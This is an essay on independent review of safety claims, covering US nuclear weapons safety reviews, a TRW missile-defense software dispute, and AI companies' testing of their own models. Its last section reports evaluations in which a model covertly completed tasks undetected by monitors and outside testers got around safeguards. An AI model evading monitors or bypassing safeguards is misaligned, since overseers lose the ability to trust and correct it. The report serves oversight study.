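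That year an Energy Department review under Gordon Moe, another former Sandia engineer, warned that "attention to safety has waned." His briefings to the Pentagon changed little. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, and Peurifoy used a half-hour meeting to tell him that Energy Secretary James Watkins did not know about the problem. In February 1990 the directors of the design laboratories raised safety issues at a House hearing, and in May the *Washington Post* ran six articles on those issues. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced on June 8 that the missiles were coming off the alert bombers. The laboratories had supplied the evidence, but the Pentagon acted only under pressure from Congress and the press.

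### The Drell panel

By then the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, had asked three physicists for an independent review. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize winner who taught at Berkeley, and John Foster, the former Livermore director who had looked into Woodruff's complaint and now worked for TRW, Ramo-Wooldridge's successor. The committee asked Watkins to give them full access to his department, the laboratories and any studies under way.

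Their December 1990 report for the House Armed Services Committee has a public part and a secret part on individual weapons. They found that 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system and that the rest did not meet the established criteria. Only a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by fire or impact. For some weapons, nobody had the data for a credible safety analysis.

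The panel's most serious finding was that, for some warheads, unintended nuclear detonations "present a greater risk than previously estimated (and believed)." For about three years, faster computers had let weapons scientists model an accidental explosion in three dimensions instead of two, and the older models had turned out to be inadequate and sometimes misleading. The public part of the report does not identify the warheads or give the size of the increase. No American weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion in an accident, and the panel commended both departments for their record since 1968. But it thought that a good record might owe something to luck and was no reason for complacency.

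Drell and his colleagues thought the existing reviews gave too much influence to the people who wanted the weapon. The service that would use a weapon chaired the safety groups, and most members reported to that service. On the senior Nuclear Weapons Council, two of the three members came from the Defense Department. The panel proposed several changes:

- For each weapon, a "red team" would search for flaws that its designers had missed. Nobody developing the weapon could belong, and the rival design laboratory would chair the review of the warhead.
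- A red team that could not settle a dispute with the designers could take it up to the two cabinet secretaries.
- A small committee of experienced civilians and retired officers would advise both secretaries directly.
- The Energy Department's member would chair the council whenever it discussed safety.
- The laboratory directors would have a formal right to take exceptional safety concerns to the secretaries.

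The panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof in disputes. Someone would have to show that a weapon was safe, and a lack of evidence that it was dangerous would no longer be enough. That rule would have helped Peurifoy in 1974, when officials answered Fowler's letter largely by commissioning more studies.

### Kidder's grades

In November 1990 Senator Edward Kennedy and four other members of Congress asked Livermore for another report by Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory. They wanted him to check the Drell panel's analysis using the same briefing materials. The panel included a former Livermore director. As in 1987, the members of Congress could guess roughly what Kidder would conclude.

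Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, gave each warhead a grade. An A meant modern electrical safety, insensitive explosive and a core that could survive a fuel fire. A B meant the first two of these features, a C only the electrical system, and a D none. There were a few pluses and minuses for partial measures. After setting aside weapons due for retirement and short-range Army weapons that he expected to go into storage, he had 11 types left:

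| Grade | Number of types | Which weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | One strategic bomb and the MX missile warhead |
| B | 6 | Four versions of another bomb and two cruise missile warheads |
| C | 3 | The Minuteman III warhead and both Trident warheads |

The grades were more useful to outsiders than the panel's public report because anyone could look up a particular warhead. But they show which features a warhead has, not how likely it is to explode. A C-graded warhead on a submarine may be safer in practice than a B-graded bomb near a busy runway.

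Kidder mostly agreed with the panel, which had singled out the new Trident II. The missile's designers had chosen the more sensitive explosive in 1983 to preserve its range, and its eight warheads sat close to a rocket motor that could detonate. But Kidder pointed out that the older Trident I raised the same concerns and that the Navy had deployed far more Trident I warheads.

Kidder and the panel also disagreed about bombs and cruise missiles. The panel wanted fire-resistant cores in every weapon that aircraft carried. Kidder replied that this would mean taking apart and rebuilding a large number of weapons, with at least one nuclear test for each of five types. He preferred to stop flying the weapons in peacetime and to keep them off planes that were refueling, starting their engines or parked near active runways. Aircraft had been involved in 84 percent of the serious accidents. His proposal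 would have been cheaper and quicker, but it would not have protected anyone in a crisis, when bombers might have to be loaded and put on alert. The panel had raised that danger when it objected to keeping the SRAM-A in reserve.

The government took an approach closer to Kidder's. On the panel's advice, the Navy began loading Trident II missiles into submarines before attaching the warheads. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, weapon retirements and new handling procedures had resolved most of the panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, and Drell no longer thought that redesigning the nuclear parts for greater safety was worth the cost.

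### The annual letter

Since the end of nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories have relied much more on checking one another. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes the system. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, is the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program.) For a warhead from Los Alamos, the yearly assessment works roughly like this, and Livermore's warheads go through the same process in reverse:

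1. Los Alamos scientists examine the latest inspections, experiments, old test data and computer simulations for any problem with safety, security or reliability.
2. A team at Livermore studies the warhead separately, using its own methods and computer models, and reports directly to the Los Alamos director.
3. A red team with members from all three laboratories challenges the assumptions and conclusions. Congress has required this step by law since 2003.
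4. The director weighs all this and signs an annual letter to the president on the condition of the warhead.

The directors and the NNSA set up the second step in 2008, and Congress later authorized and funded it. Current and former directors told the National Academies that it works because nobody wins or loses. No funding depends on the outcome, and the result goes only to the director who asked for it, so the visiting team can be blunt and the home team has less reason to be defensive.

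The same arrangement gives the director a good deal of control. The director chooses which issues the rival team examines, receives its findings and decides how to use them in the letter. The red team also reports to the director. The separate assessment might not cover an issue the director never thought to raise.

In an earlier and more extensive exercise in 1996 and 1997, separate teams built around Livermore and Los Alamos each spent years reviewing the whole of one Trident warhead, including its design, test history and inspection records. The laboratories replaced this exercise with smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome.

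### What the Academies found in 2015

The National Academies judged peer review at all three laboratories "healthy and robust." Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year, about half of them purely internal. This favorable judgment should be discounted somewhat. Congress ordered the study, but the NNSA paid for it, and committee members had direct or indirect dealings with the laboratories. The laboratories also chose the speakers who briefed the committee, and senior managers from all three sat in on its meetings. Still, a fully independent committee may not have been possible, since so few outsiders know warheads well enough.

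The examples are better evidence than the grade. Sandia's in-house reviewers had missed a mathematical error in a safety signal for a weapon's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapon systems, caught it. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how seriously aging plutonium would affect warheads, and someone with a background in nuclear fuel suggested a method that both laboratories adopted. Outsiders without much weapons experience can evidently find things that specialists overlook, if they have access to the work.

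Sandia had the most to learn from this. Los Alamos and Livermore can review each other's work on the nuclear parts, but no other American laboratory matches Sandia's expertise in the rest of the weapon. Sandia can test much more of its own work than they can, and it has an independent team that reports to its director, but everyone on that team comes from Sandia. In September 2014 the visiting committee learned that Sandia's reviews of parts and subsystems only occasionally included outside experts. That same month Sandia finished written guidance that called for many more outside experts, and the committee recommended that Sandia follow it. Los Alamos and Livermore had the opposite fault. Their reviews were vigorous, but except for the most formal ones, they had no written rules for when to hold a review, whom to include or what to do about the findings.

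Reviewers can also find a problem that nobody fixes. The Air Force or Navy sometimes declined to act on recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In one case at Sandia, the reviewers' findings were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full repair. Officials had similarly rejected most of the retrofits in Brodie's plan, though a review at least gives them a finding they have to accept or reject.

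### Two rivals with one sponsor

This system has several features that the earlier cases lacked. Livermore's reviewers can see the secret test data on a Los Alamos warhead and run their own calculations, while the officials who received Teller's letters had to choose between personal assurances. The 1968 safety limits also helped, though they took more than twenty years to have their full effect. They let Drell's panel state that nearly half the stockpile fell short of a published standard. Without them, Peurifoy and the Air Force could have gone on disagreeing about what counted as safe.

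Requiring a particular person to sign for each weapon may matter most. Peurifoy had to approve new weapons, so they got modern safety devices quickly. Nobody had to either sign for each old weapon or take it out of service, and some stayed on alert until 1990. Under the yearly letter, an identifiable person now answers for each warhead's condition. It is hard to measure how much safer these changes have made the country, since there were no accidental nuclear explosions before them either.

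The main objection is that the two rivals share a sponsor and a line of work. Livermore gains some credit by finding a flaw in a Los Alamos warhead, but neither laboratory gains by concluding that the country needs fewer warheads or fewer designers. They can also make the same mistake. Before the late 1980s, weapons scientists everywhere had to rely on two-dimensional accident models, and the error was exposed by faster computers, not by competition between the laboratories. The National Academies passed on a related worry that the laboratories were losing some of their independence as staff moved between them and the government encouraged them to share computer codes.

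Competition for work can also spoil the reviewing. In the 2000s the design laboratories competed to develop the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead, and each had to criticize the other's design in front of the officials who would choose between them. The criticism improved both designs, but it left resentment at the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that remained in 2015. Congress canceled the program before anyone built a prototype.

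The Academies nevertheless recommended more competitions, this time with prototypes that would never enter the stockpile, because designers were losing skills they could not practice on paper. Both laboratories stood to gain, so neither was likely to argue against the proposal. *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions* (Ambrose, 2016) describes objections from two outside physicists in written testimony for a House hearing in January 2016. Roy Schwitters of the University of Texas called the proposal too vague to analyze seriously. Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, agreed that competitions could refresh designers' skills but said the country would rarely need weapons with new capabilities. He suggested that designers could practice on the laboratories' work against proliferation and terrorism instead. Congress had already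 told the Energy Department to set up a program that would keep every skill in use, from designing nuclear weapons to deploying them.

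## Federal research centers review missile-defense software, 1997–2007

In 1998 a team of five scientists, two of them from Livermore, reviewed software for a missile interceptor. They had far less access to it than Livermore's reviewers get to a Los Alamos warhead. They had two months, and their data had already passed through the companies whose claim they were checking.

TRW, the successor to Ramo-Wooldridge, wrote the software. One of the scientists who reviewed it came from the Aerospace Corporation, which had long ago replaced TRW as the Air Force's missile adviser.

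### The flight of June 1997

The Pentagon wanted an interceptor that would destroy nuclear warheads in space by colliding with them. An attacker could release balloons and other decoys along with a warhead, so the interceptor had to distinguish the warhead from the decoys. Boeing was developing one of two competing versions of the kill vehicle, the part that finds and strikes the target. TRW was Boeing's software subcontractor.

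On June 24, 1997, a rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor past a mock warhead and nine decoys. The test cost $100 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *Postol vs. the Pentagon* (2002), and did not include an attempt to hit anything. Its main purpose, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), was to reduce the risk in later flights by checking that the sensor worked in space and by collecting data. Just before the launch, program officials decided to try out TRW's software on the data as well. TRW did this on the ground afterward, in roughly these steps:

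1. TRW simulated the infrared signal of each object 1,000 times, varying the characteristics it did not know exactly.
2. From the simulations it calculated the typical value and spread of a few features of each signal. These predictions are called reference data.
3. Boeing processed the sensor's real measurements, following each object by hand because the automatic tracking software was not ready.
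4. TRW's software extracted the same features from the real signals and compared them with the reference data.
5. It then ranked the objects by the probability that each was the mock warhead.

TRW reported that the mock warhead came out on top.

A partial blockage in the flow of coolant gas had left the sensor too warm, and a noisy power supply made it register nonexistent objects at more than 200 times the maximum rate Boeing had set. Boeing still called the sensor's performance "excellent." When GAO asked why, Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data under those conditions. That may be true, but readers of Boeing's summary would probably not have understood "excellent" that way.

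### Schwartz's suit and the first review

Nira Schwartz, an expert in computer image analysis, joined TRW in September 1995. She tested an extended Kalman filter, a planned addition to the software that was supposed to extract an extra feature from each signal. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter did not work and demanded that it inform the Defense Department and Boeing's predecessor on the contract. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor for defrauding the government and keep a share of any money recovered. She later added a claim that TRW had misrepresented how its software performed in the June 1997 test.

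The Justice Department can take over such a suit, and fewer than 10 percent succeed when it doesn't. To decide whether to take over this one, the department asked the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, to look into her allegations. Samuel Reed led the investigation.

Nichols Research Corporation, a contractor that already helped the program office oversee Boeing, did the first technical review. Nichols installed TRW's software on its own computer, read the code line by line and ran 48 simulated attacks. The software met Boeing's requirement in 45 of them. But Nichols had given it perfect information about what the warhead and decoys would look like, and the simulated attacks used simpler sets of objects than the June 1997 test. Nichols had also planned to run the software on the real flight data, but told GAO that it lacked the resources.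 Its engineers estimated that the work would have taken two weeks once they had everything they needed.

Nichols also examined the filter twice. In November 1996 it concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve TRW's software because it needed extensive advance knowledge about each signal. That partly supported Schwartz. But Nichols had reconstructed the filter from documents, without talking to TRW's engineers. After correcting the design in 1998, it got good results against simple threats. TRW had already dropped the filter in October 1996, saying that the kill vehicle's computer could not handle it.

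Reed doubted that Nichols could be objective. GAO's head, David Walker (2003), explained in a letter to Representative Howard Berman that Reed had no specific evidence of bias but thought that a contract with the government kept any support contractor from being fully independent. Reed asked for another review.

### Five scientists and TRW's data

The program office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group set up in 1988 to recruit experts from federally funded research centers. The group's director, not the program office, decided which centers to ask. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs, supplied Charles Meins and the lead author, Ming-Jer Tsai. Two others came from Livermore and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

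The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the Pentagon agency in charge of the program, paid for the study and set its scope. According to Godfrey's *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (2007), the agency's director said at the time that the scope was "narrowly defined to provide confidence" to the program manager that Boeing's kill vehicle would perform as required. He was describing the answer he hoped for, but the written assignment was more neutral. The team was to check whether the software was scientifically and mathematically sound, review its performance on the June 1997 data and, if time allowed, estimate how it would do in the third flight test. Reed also wanted the team to check that TRW had met all the technical requirements of its contract, but the agency considered that a question about the whole system and left it out.

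The review took six to eight months instead of the planned two, partly because Reed kept sending questions. The team wrote its own versions of the critical parts of TRW's software, which was a real check on TRW's mathematics and programming. But it used signals that Boeing and then TRW had already processed, not the sensor's raw data. These signals covered 17 seconds, or about a third of what the sensor had collected. For the reference data, the team used the results of 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations.

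The smaller number of simulations was the least serious of these limits. TRW's engineers told GAO that it reduced confidence in the reference data only from 98 percent to about 96. Statistical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so using 200 runs instead of 1,000 makes the error about 2.2 times larger, which matters little if it was small to begin with. A larger problem was that all 200 came from TRW's own model. If the model was wrong about how a decoy would look, more runs would not reveal the mistake.

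A second team can work carefully and still get the wrong answer if it relies on the same faulty sensor reading. Suppose, in an invented example, that the software must distinguish a warhead from one decoy using a single feature. The predicted value is 0.50 for the warhead and 0.60 for the decoy, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the sensor reads 0.50 for one object. If both identities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the object is the warhead is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2), or about 88 percent. But if the sensor was reading about 9 percent low, the true value was 0.55, halfway between the two predictions, and the correct probability is 50 percent. A second team given the 0.50 reading and the same predictions would still get 88 percent.

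The team's agreement with TRW therefore confirmed that TRW had done its calculation properly, but not that the software had told the warhead from the decoys, because an error in the processed signals or the reference data would have affected both results in the same way. One team member told GAO that using the companies' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not alleged that they tampered with the raw data or used the wrong reference data. That is a fair account of her allegations and a reasonable way to answer a lawsuit, but TRW's claim could still be wrong for a reason she had not thought of.

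Near the end of the flight, the software's rating of one decoy rose sharply. In a December 1997 briefing, Boeing and TRW acknowledged that if this happened in the third flight test, the interceptor might choose the decoy. They reported that TRW had changed the model that generated the reference data, and that with the new data the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. Adjusting a model after an early test is normal engineering, but it also means that a change to TRW's predictions could change the software's choice even when the sensor's measurements stayed the same.

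In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed, worked properly, and needed only some refinement or redesign to make it more robust. It had obtained essentially the same results as TRW. The team also reported that a module for filling gaps in the signals could do more harm than good, that only a few of the proposed features were usable, and that the software was fragile because it needed accurate advance knowledge of the targets. An enemy is unlikely to supply that knowledge. The team predicted that the software would succeed in the third flight test if the objects deployed as expected. Boeing, by then in charge of the whole system, chose Raytheon's kill vehicle instead of its own, so the prediction was never tested.

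### How the Justice Department used the study

In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join Schwartz's suit. Its attorneys told GAO that they had relied mainly on the reports by Nichols and the Phase One team. They also considered the views of two Army offices. This made the support for the decision look broader than it was, because one of them, the Army's missile defense command, cited the same two reports when it told the department that it did not consider the bills for TRW's work false claims. The command added that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's best efforts.

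The second office, the Army Legal Services Agency, recommended staying out of the case, citing conversations with the investigators and Schwartz's own wishes. Reed said he had not recommended staying out, and the Justice Department agreed that Schwartz had consistently wanted its help. The Army attorney on the case had not read either technical review. But agency officials told GAO that the missile defense command's letter had probably influenced theirs, so this recommendation too may have rested indirectly on the two reviews.

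The study was useful evidence on whether TRW's methods were mathematically sound, which was part of what Schwartz disputed, but much weaker evidence on whether TRW had described the flight test honestly. A lawyer who read that five government-funded scientists had obtained the same results as TRW could easily take this as independent confirmation, without the team having written anything false. The department may still have been right to stay out, because it would have had to prove fraud, which is much harder than showing that a test was inconclusive.

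Reed still believed that TRW had misrepresented its software, and his office recommended that a second independent team check the first team's report. The missile defense agency declined, saying that others had already studied the matter enough.

### What GAO concluded in 2002

In February 2002 GAO concluded that neither Nichols nor the Phase One team had "definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a companion report for Representative Edward Markey, stated that "there has been no independent verification" of what the companies said the test had shown. GAO had not repeated TRW's analysis either, because it lacked the engineers and computers.

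GAO also asked how the program office had made sure the team was independent. Program officials replied that they had relied on the federal rule on research centers' objectivity and on the centers' agreements with their sponsors, which they considered sufficient. Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society disagreed, calling the team members "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. They suggested a panel of both critics and supporters of missile defense, though they acknowledged such a panel would probably have taken longer and might have cost more. The official who commissioned the study had wanted people who already understood the problem.

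Lincoln Laboratory received $80 million a year from the missile defense agency, according to MIT Technology Review. GAO left such figures out. Walker argued that an amount would mean little without each center's total government funding for comparison, and would not by itself show a lack of independence. He wrote that Congress had established the centers to prevent conflicts of this kind. But the rule is weakest on conflicts between a center and an agency that pays it.

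GAO had also narrowed its question. Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone connected with it had falsified or covered up results, but GAO examined whether Boeing and TRW had disclosed the test's key results and limitations to the program office. It found that they had, in reports and briefings issued between August 1997 and April 1998. Walker explained that a court was about to rule on Berman's question and that GAO did not want to interfere. That reason was defensible, but companies can disclose a test's limitations and still exaggerate what it proved.

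Subrata Ghoshroy, the technical adviser on GAO's review, came to think that GAO had protected the companies. In late 2005 he accused it of suppressing evidence that they had made false statements and manipulated data to skew the results. GAO strongly denied suppressing anything. Ghoshroy also said TRW's software was based on concepts that Lincoln Laboratory had helped to develop, which would have given the laboratory's scientists a stake in the outcome. A Pentagon investigator later recorded this allegation but did not rule on it. Of the GAO authors interviewed in the Pentagon investigation, only Ghoshroy faulted the Phase One study, according to Godfrey.

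### Postol's charges and MIT's inquiry

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and critic of missile defense, took up the case in 2000 after reading about Schwartz. He had earlier disputed the Army's claim that its Patriot missiles shot down 45 of the 47 Iraqi Scuds they engaged in the 1991 Gulf War, arguing from television footage that they had almost certainly missed every warhead. The Pentagon eventually admitted that the Patriot had failed, according to MIT Technology Review.

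In May 2000 Theodore Postol of MIT wrote to the White House that Boeing and TRW had tampered with the 1997 data, that the sensor had no usable way to tell the warhead from the decoys, and that the Phase One team's analysis was faulty. He later called the team's report fraudulent. The Pentagon classified his letter. The FBI looked into his allegations at the request of 53 members of Congress, found no evidence of crime and called the matter a scientific dispute.

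Postol was working from a draft of the team's report in which Reed or one of his colleagues had blacked out words, numbers, equations and graph labels. The full version was secret. In the spring of 2001, Postol took his complaint to MIT's president, Charles Vest. A committee later reviewed why the case took so long, and *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) describes what happened next.

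MIT was unsure whether its rules on research misconduct covered a government report, and it did not start an inquiry until March 2002. Edward Crawley, a professor of aeronautics with a security clearance, led the inquiry. His first draft found no evidence of misconduct and saw no need for further investigation. After Postol sent detailed objections, Crawley still did not find misconduct, but he listed six open questions and recommended a full investigation.

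MIT assigned the investigation to outsiders with security clearances. In May 2003 the study's sponsor, now called the Missile Defense Agency, refused to let them see any classified documents, and the investigation stopped. The agency argued in part that disclosing the methods for telling warheads from decoys would seriously damage national security. The Defense Department had given the same reason for withholding documents from Schwartz's lawsuit. A court dismissed the suit in 2003, partly because those documents were unavailable. The agency that had commissioned the study could therefore decide whether anyone outside the government examined it.

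### The Godfrey investigation

In early 2006 the Defense Department took over the investigation. It appointed Brendan Godfrey, a physicist who directed the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, with Norman Augustine as his adviser. Both men had relevant ties. Godfrey's employer, the Air Force, sponsored Lincoln Laboratory. Augustine had been an MIT trustee and had run Martin Marietta, which the Pentagon had eliminated in 1994 from the competition to build this kill vehicle. Augustine disclosed his ties and pointed out that in a field with only one customer, anyone who knows the subject has probably worked in it.

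The investigators had full access. Over nine months they interviewed 49 people and reviewed more than 160 documents, many of them classified. Air Force colleagues examined the sensor's raw data and reran some of the team's calculations. The investigation considered only research misconduct, which federal policy defines as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error does not count, so a finding of no misconduct did not mean that the study was good.

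Godfrey found no misconduct by the team or by Lincoln Laboratory's managers on any of the six questions:

| MIT's open question | Godfrey's finding |
| --- | --- |
| Why did the team not mention the sensor's condition? | It should have discussed the cooling problem, but its few intended readers included people who already knew, and the data were adequate |
| Why did it analyze only 17 seconds? | It could have used 7 more, but the choice was partly a matter of professional judgment |
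| Did it accept suspicious changes in TRW's analysis, and was its summary too favorable? | TRW's explanations were correct or mostly plausible. One summary sentence was "generous," but the software's weaknesses followed immediately |
| Did it find an oscillation that was not in the signal? | No. The oscillation was there |
| Did it interpret its assignment too narrowly? | No. The assignment may have been too narrow, but that was the sponsor's decision |
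| Did GAO contradict it? | No. GAO discussed the sensor and the choice of data, and the team had not |

The finding on the sensor is the most serious criticism. Godfrey wrote that leaving such information out of a journal article might amount to misconduct. He excused it here because the classified report was meant for about ten people and those involved in the test knew about the problem. This is a good defense for readers who were missile engineers, but by MIT's account the intended readers also included the Justice Department, whose lawyers had not taken part in the test and had to decide how much to trust it.

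The 7 extra seconds of data mattered less than critics had expected. The critics believed that up to 11 more seconds were usable and would have led the software to pick a decoy. Godfrey's colleagues found 7 usable seconds before the images began to streak and objects left the sensor's view for good. The software ranked the mock warhead first throughout, although the probability it assigned to one decoy rose significantly in the final seconds. Tsai and Meins said they had used the same 17 seconds as TRW because they were checking TRW's analysis. As a result, TRW had in effect selected the evidence for the review of its own work.

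Godfrey rejected several of Postol's claims. Postol had argued that the team could not have found an oscillation in the warhead's signal because there was none. He apparently relied on a graph of how strongly the signal varied at each frequency, which showed no separate peak. A much larger peak at zero frequency hid it, and the censored copy had no scale that would have let Postol work this out. An expert on Kalman filters reran some of the team's calculations and got the same results. The question about the filter had no bearing on the flight, since TRW had already removed it. Postol had also written that data on a partly inflated balloon had disappeared because the balloon looked too much like the warhead. The missing object was a different decoy, small and too faint to follow easily, and TRW included it in a later version.

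Godfrey could not fully check one of TRW's explanations. Some of the reference data had changed significantly between TRW's first and second analyses of the flight, and TRW blamed an error in the module that filled gaps in the signals. Godfrey found this mostly plausible, though he could not see why the error would have shifted some of the predictions in the direction it did. Only rerunning the simulations could have resolved this, and that was beyond the scope of both the team's study and his own.

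He also accepted that TRW had updated its predictions after the flight to include the actual cloud cover and sensor temperature. He considered this reasonable in an experiment, provided that TRW disclosed it, but not generally in a test meant to verify that a system works. An interceptor in a real attack would have to choose its target before anyone could make such corrections. Godfrey therefore found that the missile defense agency and the companies had overstated the result when they said the test had demonstrated that the software could pick out a warhead.

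Both sides in the fraud case relied on advisers with something at stake. Godfrey criticized Reed for relying mainly on Schwartz, who stood to gain money if her suit succeeded, and recommended that investigators use disinterested technical advisers in such cases. He also blamed the Defense Department for the long delay before his investigation. The *Boston Globe* had named Tsai and Meins in February 2002, and Godfrey did not clear them until January 2007. They asked for a simple public statement that they had been cleared.

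## AI companies that test their own models

The Pentagon could ask people outside TRW to review TRW's software, but an AI company does most of the review of its models itself. Before it releases a model (a trained AI system, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT), it sets the thresholds for danger, picks the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. It then usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. Outsiders can learn far more about a model from its card than they could about a warhead. Anthropic's card for one September 2026 model is more than 200 pages long.

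### Who tests and who decides

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are safety frameworks, published rules on which test results require which safeguards. All three work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests whether a model has it, and adds protections if it does.

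At Anthropic, a Frontier Red Team tests its models' hacking ability, and alignment researchers study whether the models act against the wishes of the people they work for. An Alignment Stress-Testing Team criticizes the company's risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic gave one of its draft reviews to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Under that year's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided on releases, then informed the board and a trust that elects some of the board's members. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes further changes to how the company governs and reviews such reports, and a review that takes place before its staff start using a new model.

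Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes the first judgment, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires any model that reaches a "critical capability level" to have a safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body has to approve the case before the model's general release.

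These arrangements separate the testers from the people who build the model, but the testers still report their findings to executives who also have to worry about revenue and rivals. At Sandia, Robert Peurifoy could keep a new weapon out of the stockpile by refusing to approve it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to that power, but the company has given the job to its co-founders.

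### One model, from threshold to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is detailed enough for readers to follow the whole process. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, and vetted organizations can get Mythos, which refuses fewer requests about biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic writes and publishes these definitions itself, and it revised the second in August 2026.

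Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the first threshold without trying to prove that it was. Deciding whether it had passed the second was harder. In one test, the model had to work out from a set of measurements what makes an RNA sequence score well, then design better sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data and the results of 57 skilled people for comparison. On average, the model beat three quarters of them, and in one of its eight attempts it predicted scores better than the best person did. In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Some of the biologists were plant specialists and others were general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible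 without the model.

These results seem uncomfortably close to replacing scarce expertise. But Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the second threshold, mainly because experts said it rarely had original ideas, gave overoptimistic plans, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert, the biologists gave the model a median of 2. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0.

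That is a reasonable reading, because designing a weapon is much messier than solving a puzzle with a score. But the decision rests on judgment. The model passed several of the "benchmarks of notable capability" that Anthropic had set for the tests, but passing them does not automatically trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's card, agreed with the company's decision on biology but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. He thinks Anthropic's judgments of this kind usually turn out well.

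A tester also has to draw out everything the model can do. A half-hearted attempt makes the model look safer, much as the Army made the Bradley look safer by avoiding shots at its ammunition. Anthropic gave its experts web search, research tools and a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. In some automated tests, the model had up to 24 hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the helpful-only version still refused occasionally, and that some of the weaknesses the experts saw may be worse in that version than in the one it released. Outsiders can see how many attempts the model had and how long they lasted, but cannot rerun them with better instructions.

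The company can also decide that a test doesn't count. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only model scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but such a test is useless as a warning if a low score counts as reassuring and a high score counts as inconclusive.

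Safeguards reduce how much depends on these judgments. Anthropic applied extra biology restrictions to Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged the model to be below the second threshold. For hacking, Fable 5.1 has a fast detector that flags suspicious requests and a second model that helps decide whether to block them. Outsiders can check this step best, because anyone can try the public model.

Outside testers do find weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, found in its first public report that it could get around the safeguards of every system it tried. The time needed to find a general method of doing so had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government. Other failures are visible only from inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters for chemical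 and biological requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The written judgment sums up all this in a word such as "low." For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to judge whether the model had become better at secretly doing things its monitors should catch. In one test, the model succeeded undetected 22 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent of the time with it. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had succeeded 15 percent of the time either way, against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining its oversight. Readers can see the figures and disagree, because the new model reached 22 percent against a stronger monitor.

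Anthropic published the card and released the model on September 1, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the new prices and business features that came with the release. Outsiders can read the safety case for the release, but not any internal arguments about whether to wait.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave people too little time to deal with new dangers. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of progress.

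The company stopped running its automated tests for this because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. It now relies most on its staff's experience of working with a model. It also has a test built from real engineering problems, and it thinks a model that could fully substitute for its researchers would score at least 85 percent. In addition, it has internal measures of research speed, which it mostly keeps secret.

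METR has reviewed this argument several times. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

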